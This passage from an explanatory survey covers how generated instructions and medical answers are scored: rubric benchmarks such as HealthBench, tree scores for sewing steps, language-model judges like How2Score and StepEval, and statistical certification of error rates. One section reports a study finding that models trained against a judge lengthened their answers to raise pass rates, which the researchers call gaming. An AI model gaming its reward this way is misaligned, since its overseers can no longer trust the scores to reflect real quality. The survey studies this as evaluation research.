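GPT-4o also graded more strictly than the human assessors. Using the same human-edited lists, the assessors judged that answers fully stated 35.6% of the nuggets, while GPT-4o judged that they fully stated 27.2%, mainly because it labelled many more as partly stated. GPT-4o and the assessors can therefore rank systems similarly and still disagree about how complete the answers are.

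These scores measure only recall, and *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) cautions that evaluators must balance them against answer length. The 2025 track had 105 longer, multi-part questions, and assessors linked each nugget to one part of the question. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe a separate check of whether each sentence is supported by the document it cites. This can catch an invented claim that isn't covered by the nugget list, but not a mistake copied from the source.

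### Criteria that subtract points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, can penalize a candidate for what it contains as well as for what it omits. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it consists of 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for the answer to each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A model judge, normally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the answer meets:

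score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Under the grading prompt in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a negative criterion is met only when the undesirable behaviour is present. Such criteria are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, and about 30% of those criteria described content to avoid.

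An invented set of criteria for the switch shows the effect. Turning off the power before touching the switch earns 10 points, removing the old switch earns 5, and having the reader handle a live switch costs 10. Candidate A gets 15/15, or 1. B and C each get (5 − 10)/15, or −0.33, so the dangerous candidates finally score below zero. (HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations, but sets a negative overall average to 0.)

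HealthBench includes physician judgements for testing the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of them, covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would usually agree with them. HealthBench therefore uses *macro F1*, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". On this metric, the same judge would score only about 0.44.

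GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B reached 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians judged against one another. Models therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but that agreement is limited, since physicians split on 22.5% of the combinations. The reviewers of *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, agreed somewhat more, at 0.756.

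Borgohain and Mariathas examined why the physicians disagreed. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained very little of the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation raised the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so stating the goal and its conditions more precisely should help people check instructions, but probably only a little.

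Two judges that match physicians about equally well can still give different scores. *MeditronFO* compared HealthBench scores for gpt-oss-120b with those OpenAI had published. Its scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's with Gemma-4-31B as the judge and 16.3 points higher with a Qwen model. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge.

### What an average score hides

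As with an average of step similarities, an answer that states four of five required points scores 0.8 even if the missing one is essential. Weighting the points reduces this problem. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, one safety criterion adds 6 points if the answer passes and subtracts 5 if it fails, while a formatting criterion can subtract only 1 point. This is meant to stop a tidy but dangerous answer from scoring well. But when points are summed, an answer can still make up for a failure on one criterion with points from others. If a set of criteria has 100 positive points, an answer that earns all of them but makes one error worth −10 still scores 0.90.

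Averaging over many answers hides even more. Suppose that a procedure has ten required steps and a model includes each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. Its average coverage is 0.95, but the probability that an answer has all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

If a model includes each of ten required steps 95% of the time, and omissions are independent, about four in ten answers lack at least one step. With 20 steps, nearly two-thirds do. Real omissions are unlikely to be independent. With ten steps, an average coverage of 0.95 is compatible with any share of complete answers from 50%, if the model never omits more than one step at a time, to 95%, if it omits either all ten steps or none. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of answers that contain every required point.

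Some tests already require a model to get every part right. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares models on several medical benchmarks, reports the share of PhysicianBench cases in which the model passed every checkpoint. For HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, it reports mean scores with partial credit.

All-or-nothing scoring also compounds the checker's mistakes. If a model judge recognizes 95% of the points that are present, it will pass only 60% of the answers that contain all ten. At 83%, roughly GPT-4's rate of agreement with the physicians in *K-QA*, it would pass 16%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore needs a much more accurate checker than averaging does, or a person to recheck the answers that fail.

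### Errors that no point covers

Checking an answer against a list of points catches only errors that affect those points. Coverage, like any recall score, ignores additions such as the instruction to mix bleach with ammonia. *K-QA*'s hallucination rate would also miss the instruction unless one of the doctors' statements contradicted it. HealthBench would subtract points only if a physician had foreseen the danger.

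*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of gap matters. The researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each answer, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed warnings and invented studies. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

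The researchers then scored both versions with the benchmark's own criteria and calculated:

discrimination = share of pairs where the original scores higher + half the share of ties

HealthBench reached 0.599, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11, was close to chance. The most common outcome was a tie. In the paper's opening illustration, an answer with a hundredfold overdose gets essentially the same score as the safe one. Two other model judges also produced mostly ties, so GPT-4.1's mistakes are not the main explanation.

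Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors most often missed when answers were checked against the criteria, although reviewers agreed strongly that these errors were serious. This is a problem for scoring instructions, which are full of temperatures, times and quantities. A checker applying the criterion "gives a safe cooking temperature for chicken" has to know the right number, unless the criterion includes it, as in "tells the cook to heat the chicken to 165°F".

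In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues started with very specific criteria and removed those that checked particular facts. On the hardest errors, discrimination fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

They also tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each known type of error. It caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but someone has to know the types of error in advance, and the judge often flagged real studies as invented. The second checked each claim against web searches. In 380 pairs where the criteria had produced a tie, it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had checked whether those claims were wrong.

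The experiment shows that an answer can score high on a list of criteria and still contain a dangerous mistake, even when physicians wrote the list. Because the errors were artificial, it doesn't show how often current models make them.

### Who chooses the points

Evaluators can also disagree about what an answer must contain, and a longer list of requirements makes every answer look less complete. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) had GPT-4o pick the must-have statements from experts' explanations of exam questions, then compared its choices with a medical student's. The two agreed on 80.9% of 293 statements, with a moderate kappa of 0.554. At TREC, GPT-4o labelled 70% of its own nuggets vital, while assessors labelled 59% of theirs vital for the same 20 questions.

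The points usually come from a reference and share its gaps, whoever chooses them. A step that the reference omits will not become a required point, and a good answer that uses a different method can fail every point.

### Thousands of correct orders

Order is harder to put into a list because many tasks allow some steps to be swapped but not others. Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* by describing every valid order. They used 22 patterns from a fabric shop's website: five each of shirts, dresses, pants and skirts, and two jumpsuits.

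Each valid way to assemble a garment becomes a tree, with the separate pieces of fabric at the bottom, the finished garment at the top, and a node in between for every seam that joins two pieces or closes one piece on itself. A pattern has 1,709 valid trees on average, with means ranging from 3.6 for skirts to 5,017 for shirts. That is too many to draw by hand, so for each pattern the researchers wrote a set of rules that generates the trees.

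To score a candidate, GPT-4o lists the pieces mentioned in each step, and a program builds a tree from the lists. One skirt has an over skirt (A), an under skirt (B) and a waistband (C):

| Step | What it adds to the tree |
|---|---|
| Sew the left side seams of A and B together | A + B → AB |
| Sew the right side seams together | AB → AB₁ |
| Sew C to the top edge | AB₁ + C → finished skirt |
| Fold C over and stitch it down | Nothing |
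| Hem the bottom edge | Nothing |

The program compares this tree with every valid one and keeps the best result:

tree score = max over valid trees g of F1(candidate's tree, g)

F1 here counts the joins that match exactly, including what each piece was already attached to. Suppose the order above is the only valid one and a candidate omits the right seam. Its tree has two joins, and only the first matches, because the waistband now goes onto AB instead of AB₁. F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. Taking the maximum means that a candidate isn't penalized for an unusual but valid order.

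Geiger and colleagues had GPT-4o write instructions for each pattern with eight different prompts, 176 sets in all. They counted the errors by hand, including wrong, missing and misplaced steps and misused terms. The next table shows the correlation between each metric and the number of errors per step, which should be close to −1 for a good metric. It also shows average scores for 22 of the sets before and after the researchers shuffled the steps.

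| Metric | Correlation with errors | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.111 | 0.127 | 0.126 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.179 | 0.377 | 0.322 |
| BERTScore | −0.080 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Tree score | −0.599 | 0.512 | 0.272 |

The correlations for BLEU and BERTScore were not statistically significant. The tree score accounts for about 36% of the variation in errors, and ROUGE-L for about 3%. Part of this advantage may come from the references, since the older metrics compared each candidate with a single handwritten text while the tree score used all the valid orders. The difference in references can't explain the shuffling result. Shuffling made the instructions impossible to follow, but BLEU and BERTScore barely changed, while the tree score fell by almost half. The tree score probably didn't fall further because a seam between two loose pieces looks the same wherever it appears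 in the text.

Ratings from people who sew give the tree score much weaker support. Twenty of them each read four sets of instructions and rated every step, then the whole set, from 1 to 5. (The paper gives the total as 110 sets, but its statistics imply 80.) The tree score's highest correlation was 0.23, with ratings of whether a step made sense after the previous one. Its correlation with ratings of whether the garment could be assembled from the instructions was 0.05, effectively zero. The older metrics mostly had slightly negative correlations with the ratings. Nobody sewed a garment from the instructions, so it isn't clear whether the raters or the tree score would have better predicted the result.

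The method also depends on instructions written to suit it. The researchers told GPT-4o to name every piece by its letter and include no more than one seam per step, which ordinary instructions don't do. The trees also record which pieces to join and when, but not which edges, so a candidate could leave out the hem or attach a sleeve by the wrong end and still get a perfect score.

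## Does a language model holding the reference judge instructions better?

A list of required points covers only what its author thought to include. An evaluator can instead give a language model the whole reference and the whole candidate, and ask whether anything in the candidate would stop a reader from reaching the goal. A model judge can accept a paraphrase, detect that two steps are in the wrong order, and flag a hazard that no list mentions. In the two largest tests on everyday instructions, model judges' verdicts matched people's about four times in five.

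### One serious error is enough

Chang and colleagues published such a method, How2Score, with *How2Everything* in February 2026. The judge receives the goal, the available resources, the reference and the candidate. It then lists every *critical failure*, meaning an omission, addition, contradiction, severe vagueness or other fault that would prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. A candidate passes only if the list is empty, and a model's score is its pass rate:

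pass rate = candidates with no critical failure / all candidates

The judge listed two failures in the candidate answer for the apartment sale. The answer omits the 30-day wait, and it includes the transfer of the share without a check that the co-owners have had their chance to buy. An average over steps would give partial credit for the notary and the letters, but How2Score gives none.

The judge's instructions describe the reference as reliable but not as the only valid method. In one worked example, a meditation guide has the reader sit on a chair where the reference says to sit cross-legged, and the instructions treat this as acceptable. Another example is harder to defend. The reference for a red lentil dish soaks the lentils for eight hours, and the candidate soaks them for 30 minutes before simmering them in water. The instructions label this a critical failure, although many cooks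 simmer red lentils without soaking them at all. The candidate deserves to fail anyway, because the goal requires an oven and it doesn't use one, but a judge that learns from this example may treat a harmless departure from the reference as an error.

### Agreement with people

To test the method, Chang and colleagues had three paid annotators look for critical failures in 200 candidates. They measured how well the annotators agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

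alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In early trials it was 0.273, because some annotators flagged every difference from the reference and others missed obvious failures in fluent text. After better training and a qualification test, it rose to 0.593. The annotators agreed much less on where the first failure occurred, with an alpha of 0.307.

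People marked about half of the 200 candidates as failing, so chance disagreement would be about 50%. An alpha of 0.593 then means that any two annotators disagreed on about 20% of candidates. There were three annotators and two possible verdicts, so the annotators were not unanimous on about three candidates in ten.

Five language models acting as judges matched the majority verdict on 76.5% to 83.0% of the candidates, with GPT-5 the highest. Chang and colleagues then trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to copy GPT-5's verdicts, a process called distillation, so that other researchers could repeat the scoring cheaply. The distilled judge matched the majority 80.5% of the time. Its published accuracy on good and bad candidates implies these counts:

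| | People found no critical failure | People found a critical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the candidate | 83 | 20 |
| Judge failed the candidate | 19 | 78 |

The judge passed 51.5% of candidates and the annotators passed 51%. The rates are close because the judge wrongly passed about as many candidates as it wrongly failed. People found a critical failure in 20 of the 103 candidates it passed, and a fifth of its verdicts were wrong overall, so agreement is again much higher at the system level than at the item level.

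These error rates also depend on the candidates. The judge passed about 20% of the bad candidates in this sample, but it passed only 0.06% of the answers from a small model at the start of its training. Blatantly broken instructions are easy to catch, but a strong model's mistakes are probably harder to see, so the judge could miss more than 20% of them.

*StepBench*, published in October 2026, applies the same definition of critical failure to procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. Rahmani and colleagues also had three people check 200 candidates, and got similar results. Alpha was 0.612, GPT-5 matched the majority on 85.5% of candidates, and a distilled judge called StepEval matched it on 82.5%. When two annotators agreed, the third agreed with them on 87.2% to 90.5% of candidates. That range excludes the hardest candidates, on which the other two disagreed, so the judges may be closer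 to an individual annotator than the figures suggest.

Neither team tested ROUGE or BERTScore against the same human verdicts, so we don't know how much better the judges do on instructions. In the older comparisons on other kinds of answers, GPT-4's lead over BERTScore ranged from slight to large.

The evidence that the judges can rank models is better. Chang and colleagues had four different judges score models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. All four produced the same ranking, so none changed the order in favour of its own family. Rahmani and colleagues compared StepEval's pass rates with scores on tasks that have known answers and need no judge. Across 14 model configurations, the pass rate had a rank correlation of 0.96 with scores on reordering shuffled steps and 0.93 with scores on spotting a step from another procedure. Some of this agreement must reflect general ability,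 since a better model tends to do better on any test, but a judge whose verdicts were mostly noise could not produce it.

### Cake flour and Linux

Two examples from *StepBench* show what the judge can do that counting words can't. In the first, the goal is to make cake flour from all-purpose flour. The reference says to measure a cup of flour, replace two tablespoons of it with cornstarch, and sift the mixture five times. A candidate from Llama 3.1 8B says to sift the flour repeatedly but never mentions cornstarch. StepEval failed it on the grounds that sifting does not change what the flour is made of.

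The second goal is to find out how long a Linux computer has been running. The reference uses the command "uptime -p", and the candidate uses "uptime". StepEval passed the candidate because leaving out "-p" changes only how the computer displays the answer.

ROUGE-1 would rank these two candidates correctly. On the shortened steps printed in the paper, the flour candidate scores 0.41 and the Linux candidate 0.73. But a copy of the flour reference with every mention of cornstarch removed would score 0.81, higher than the correct Linux answer, even though a cook who followed it would end up with ordinary flour.

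### Knowing the page is not enough

Chang and colleagues also investigated whether a model that has learned the source web pages gets a higher pass rate. They measured this learning by the model's perplexity on the pages:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity close to 1 means the model has almost memorized the text. The researchers continued training two models on data in which some pages appeared up to ten times, then had them write procedures for goals taken from those pages.

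| Times the model saw the page | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model: perplexity | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 7-billion-parameter model: pass rate (%) | 14.0 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter model: perplexity | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32-billion-parameter model: pass rate (%) | 33.3 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 38.1 | 37.9 |

After ten exposures, the smaller model could predict the pages almost perfectly, but its pass rate had risen only from 14.0% to 16.5%. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from the first exposure. Predicting a page is therefore a different ability from writing valid instructions for its goal.

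This is only indirect evidence about ROUGE and BERTScore, because perplexity measures what a model has learned, not what its answers look like. The models were given a goal, not the opening of the page, and may not have reproduced the page's wording. A candidate that copied the reference would presumably have passed.

In a more relevant experiment, Chang and colleagues trained models to imitate 100,000 reference procedures, which should make their answers more like references. The pass rates of two models that could already follow instructions fell, one from 30.2% to 22.1% and the other from 35.3% to 32.5%. The answers also became shorter, and How2Score tends to favour longer ones, so imitation may not be the only reason for the drop.

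### A much smaller judge

A judge model doesn't have to generate text. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) trains an encoder to read a question, a reference and a candidate, and output the probability that the candidate is correct. The encoder has 210 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as the distilled How2Score judge, and takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor.

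BERT-as-a-Judge learns which differences matter from about a million labelled examples, whereas BERTScore applies a fixed formula. A larger language model labelled the examples, and 11 people who checked a sample agreed with its labels 97.5% of the time.

The next table compares its accuracy with that of a conventional method, which extracts the final answer by searching for a set phrase and then checks it against the reference. For questions about a passage, this check uses ROUGE-L.

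| Type of question | Conventional method | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Answer found in a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

The encoder did about as well as general-purpose judges up to 70 times its size. It also remained accurate on question sets that were not in its training data, reaching 88.2% on one set of passage questions where the ROUGE-L method reached 67.0%.

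All of these questions have short answers that are clearly right or wrong. A repair guide can go wrong at any step, and a detail the reader needs may be worded quite differently in the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues leave open-ended tasks, including summarization and instruction following, to later work. A similar encoder could fairly easily be trained on the tens of thousands of existing How2Score verdicts, but it would learn GPT-5's mistakes along with its good judgements. An encoder that outputs one probability also can't identify which step is wrong.

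### Longer answers pass more often

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and a model in training can exploit this. Chang and colleagues used How2Score verdicts as a training reward. In their main runs, they added a second reward for staying close to the reference's length, which averaged 97 tokens. They also tried two models without the length reward.

| Model | Pass rate with length reward | Average tokens | Pass rate without it | Average tokens |
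|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.5% | 98 | 54.4% | 130 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 97 | 67.0% | 149 |

Without the length reward, Qwen3-8B's answers were about 50% longer and its pass rate was 18 points higher. The researchers interpret this as gaming. In an earlier experiment, they found that padding a procedure could raise its score even when they tried not to add information.

Some of the extra length may still have been useful, since instructions often fail by leaving out times, quantities and temperatures. A recipe is better, for example, when it adds "on high, with the lid on, for 15 minutes". The pass rates alone don't show whether the longer answers gave better instructions or just padding, and the researchers don't report human ratings of those answers.

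Controlling the length reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the main results, where every model had to write a fixed number of short steps, a candidate longer by 10% of the reference's length had about 16% higher odds of passing. That would raise a pass rate of 49% to about 53%, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

### Strict and lenient judges

A pass rate means little without the name of the judge. Three judges scored the same answers from Qwen3-8B, before and after the training with the length reward:

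| Judge | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled judge | 38.5% | 48.6% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5 | 32.6% | 41.4% | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.1% | 28.1% | 8.0 |

All three judges found similar improvements in the model. But one rated nearly half of the trained model's procedures usable, while another rated little more than a quarter usable. A pass rate alone therefore doesn't show how many of a model's instructions work.

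A single judge can also be inconsistent, especially about vagueness. One goal in *How2Everything* involves copying DNA in a machine that repeatedly heats and cools it, and the reference gives every temperature and time. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote only that the user should run the program "with appropriate cycling conditions". Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the user should run a program "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair". Neither answer gives a temperature, but the judge passed Claude's and failed Gemini's for being too vague. The judge had been told that a phrase like "appropriate value" can make a procedure useless.

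*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar weakness in a judge that compared answers to Korean legal questions with official answers. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of verdicts. When it erred, it often accepted generic answers that omitted a necessary detail, such as which ministry was responsible. It also rejected good answers for being more specific than a brief reference. Both errors matter for actionability because they favor vague answers over ones that tell the reader exactly what to do.

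### Faulty references and model judges

How2Score and StepEval both describe the reference to the judge as "guaranteed to achieve the goal", but not every reference is. In *StepBench*, GPT-4.1 edited the wikiHow procedures to remove unnecessary steps and correct the order. Three people compared 200 edited versions with the originals, and a majority accepted 81.5% of them. Some of the rest may only have an unnecessary step, but others may be missing a necessary one.

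The annotators behind the 81.5% judged the editing, not whether the steps reach the goal, so the figure doesn't measure how many references work. Experts co-wrote 96.1% of the source articles, which is some reassurance, but wikiHow marks only 59 of the 2,920 as physically tested by its staff.

This problem wouldn't show up in the agreement figures, because the annotators who checked the candidates also saw the reference. If a reference leaves out the check for live wires, the judge and the annotators may all pass a candidate that leaves it out too. Chang and colleagues also excluded procedures that require specialist knowledge from their human test, so the test provides little evidence about legal or medical instructions, where an annotator would be least likely to notice a faulty reference.

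### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge also has to use knowledge that isn't in the reference. The reference for the apartment sale lists five steps but doesn't rank them, so the judge has to work out that the 30-day wait is essential and that the exact form of the letter probably isn't. How2Score tells the judge to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible, but deciding which omissions are critical requires some.

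A judge's own knowledge causes problems when it conflicts with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and checked whether judges followed the new references. The judges often relied on what they already believed instead. When the new reference matched their belief, they were almost as accurate as with the original references, so they had understood the task and were overriding references that conflicted with their beliefs.

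*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) also cites evidence that judges often ignore a wrong reference. But it describes how judges that see another evaluator's scores move towards those scores, even when told to disregard them. It is therefore hard to predict whether a judge will follow the material it receives or its own beliefs.

Overriding the reference can help. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a manual check of 30 verdicts. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer to a different, more natural reading of an ambiguous question. Many users would have been happy with that answer. Similarly, a judge that knows the safe temperature for chicken might reject a candidate that copies 145°F from a faulty recipe.

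But the judge's knowledge can be wrong too. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered each question themselves before assessing a given answer. This made them better at catching errors when their own answer was right, but when it was wrong, they used it as a reference and rejected correct answers. The paper also notes that judges are generally better at recognizing correct answers than incorrect ones, which is a drawback when the goal is to catch dangerous instructions.

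An evaluator can test whether a judge follows incorrect references by planting errors in some of them. Suppose a reference says 145°F when the safe temperature is 165°F. If the judge passes a candidate that says 145°F, it is following the reference. If it also fails a candidate that says 165°F, it would penalize a model for giving the safe temperature.

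## What can these metrics certify?

To *certify* a claim about answers is to support it with evidence and a known limit on the chance of being wrong. For example, an evaluator can certify that at least 95% of a model's recipes work, but only for a stated set of recipes and a stated way of deciding whether each one works. An average BERTScore of 0.9 is not enough to certify any claim about the recipes.

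People who see a high score may want to conclude that an answer is correct, that it is safe to follow, that one model is better than another, or that most of a model's answers are correct. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

### Certifying that one answer is correct

The simplest rule is to accept every answer that scores at least some threshold t and reject the rest. In the power-switch example, the safe candidate A has a ROUGE-1 of 0.348 and the dangerous candidate B has 0.917. No threshold can accept A and reject B, because accepting A requires t to be at most 0.348 and rejecting B requires t to be above 0.917.

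Candidate C, which reverses the steps, and an exact copy of the reference both score 1.000 on ROUGE-1. Any rule that uses only this score, however elaborate, must therefore treat them alike, although only the copy is safe.

This counterexample proves that no ROUGE-1 threshold classifies every answer correctly. A threshold could still be useful, and even right 99% of the time in practice, because the counterexample doesn't show how often real answers look like B or C. Measuring a threshold's accuracy on real answers requires human labels.

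Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, collected such labels for 1,455 answers from four systems. The questions came from MS MARCO, a dataset that provides web passages for answering each question.

| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People judged the answer correct | 285 | 815 |
| People judged the answer incorrect | 19 | 336 |

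Of the 304 answers that scored above 0.5, 94% were correct, so a high score was evidence that an answer was correct. But the same threshold would reject 815 of the 1,100 correct answers.

If those 304 answers were a random sample of similar ones, an evaluator could state with 95% confidence that at most about 9% of answers scoring above 0.5 are wrong. This certifies an error rate for a group of answers, and it relies on the human labels, since the score only determines which answers belong to the group. The error rate could be quite different for a current model or for long instructions.

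One of the 19 wrong answers had a perfect score because it matched a wrong reference. The question was at what gestational age a woman can feel a fetus move, and both the answer and the reference were "37 to 41 weeks", which is when most babies are born. People judged only 73.5% of the references in this collection to be correct. The researchers re-examined 30 of the rejected references and found that nearly all were wrong.

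### Certifying that an answer is safe

Safety and correctness are separate properties of an answer. A recipe that leaves the glazed nuts soft is incorrect but harmless. Instructions for replacing an old switch may work even if they never mention the power supply, but the reader risks electrocution.

Someone has to decide which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable before any test of safety can begin. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call this risk assessment and distinguish it from evaluation, which tests whether failures occur, how often and under which conditions. A similarity score can't replace either, because it doesn't record which differences from the reference could hurt someone.

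Safety also requires a much lower error rate. A rate of 6% among accepted answers might be tolerable for trivia, but not for electrical work. Dangerous errors may be so rare that a labelled sample of a few hundred answers contains none, leaving the evaluator no evidence of whether the metric would detect one.

### Certifying that one model is better

More questions don't cancel a metric's bias towards one model's style, but they do make the result look more certain.

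Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured this problem in machine translation. They used GEMBA, a metric in which a language model scores translations on the same scale as human raters, to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems' human ratings. The intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. They were also very narrow, so a reader would have had no warning that they were unreliable.

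ROUGE and BERTScore use different scales from human ratings, so a confidence interval for a difference in ROUGE scores does not give a confidence interval for the difference in human ratings.

A model can also improve without its score changing. In the MS MARCO data, ROUGE-L ranked the systems much as people did, but its correlation with human judgements of individual answers was only 0.31 for one system. Chaganty and colleagues point out that a developer could correct many bad answers with little effect on ROUGE, or raise ROUGE without making the answers better.

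In the study of Python code described earlier, the ROUGE-L ranking never conflicted with the developers' judgment when two models' scores differed by more than ten points. A gap that large is good evidence of which model developers would judge better in another pair of similar models doing similar tasks. It is weaker evidence if one of the new models has learned to imitate the references, because the earlier comparisons may not have included such a model.

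### Certifying a share of correct answers

No formula converts an average similarity score into a share of correct answers. The direct method is to draw answers at random and have people check them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random answers contain no failures is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 200 answers, this chance is 5% when p is about 1.5%. An evaluator who finds no failures in 200 answers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1.5%. If the rate were any higher, a clean sample would be less than 5% likely. Finding some failures raises the limit:

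| Failures found in 200 answers | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 8.3% |

If people check 200 of a model's answers and no more than four fail, they can certify that at least 95% of the model's answers are correct. To certify a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, they would have to check 2,995 answers without finding a failure.

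The limit applies only to the population that the sample came from. If the evaluator drew the questions from a cookbook, the limit doesn't cover users' questions about plumbing. It also may not hold after the developer updates the model.

The 1.5% limit also depends on how reliably the checkers catch failures. If they miss one failure in five, the limit becomes about 1.9%. If a faulty reference makes them miss the same failure every time, a larger sample won't help.

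Repeating the test until the model passes also invalidates the result. Suppose a model's failure rate is just above 1.5%. One sample of 200 has about a 5% chance of containing no failures, but an evaluator who draws 20 separate samples has about a 64% chance of getting at least one with no failures.

### Using a metric to save human labels

A metric can make human checks go further without replacing them. The evaluator scores every answer with the metric, has people check a random few, and uses the scores to correct for luck in the draw:

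estimate = average human label + λ × (average metric score of unchecked answers − average metric score of checked answers)

Suppose people check 200 answers and find 80% of them correct (the figures are invented). The average ROUGE-L is 0.42 for those answers and 0.40 for 10,000 unchecked ones, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. If λ, the weight on the metric, is 0.8, the estimate becomes:

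0.80 + 0.8 × (0.40 − 0.42) = 0.784

Even a bad metric doesn't bias the estimate. Both groups are random draws from the same answers, so their average scores differ only by chance, and the correction averages zero over many draws. A useless metric gets a weight near zero. A metric that consistently gives higher scores to answers people rate lower can still help, with a negative weight.

The benefit depends on the correlation, ρ, between the metric and the human labels. With n checked and N unchecked answers and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is a fraction of what it would be with human labels alone:

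fraction = 1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)

When N is much larger than n, the variance falls by a fraction of about ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the number of labels needed falls by about the same fraction.

| Correlation | Fall in variance | Checks needed to match 200 without the metric | Narrowing of the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 182 | 5% |
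| 0.5 | 25% | 150 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 38 | 56% |

In the study of plant descriptions, BERTScore's correlation with accuracy was 0.32, which would save about 20 checks out of 200. If there were only as many unchecked answers as checked ones, it would save about 10.

Chaganty and colleagues introduced this approach to language evaluation, using a standard statistical technique called control variates. They proved that no other unbiased method using the same labels and scores has a lower worst-case variance, but the metrics of the time reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13% on summaries and MS MARCO answers.

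Disagreement between human judges was part of the reason, since even a perfect metric can't predict which judge will be strict. The researchers reduced this disagreement by having people edit each summary until it was good, instead of rating it. This cut the noise relative to real differences in quality by about two-thirds, but raised the cost per summary from $0.15 to about $0.40. Asking cooks to correct a recipe instead of grading it might have a similar effect.

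*Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a wider range of statistics, including regression coefficients. *PPI++* (2023) added an automatic choice of λ that makes the method essentially never worse than using human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. Training a model judge on the same 200 labels later used to correct it would break this condition.

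Researchers have since applied the method to language models. Work that Boyeau and colleagues published in 2025 covers win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer. For differences between translation systems, Gao and colleagues calculated how many human labels each metric could save across six sets of translations:

| Metric | Share of human labels saved |
|---|---|
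| BLEU | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| BERTScore | 2.5% to 11.3% |
| Best metric for each set | 9.3% to 18.6% |

These savings are small partly because a metric usually tracks the difference between two translations less well than the quality of either one. Still, the corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, even with GEMBA as the metric.

The standard version of the test can produce too many false positives when samples are very small. In simulations with 20 labels, it found a difference where none existed up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A version that repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, and so doesn't assume they follow a bell curve, kept the rate at about 5%.

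For a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts, an evaluator can instead correct for its known error rates:

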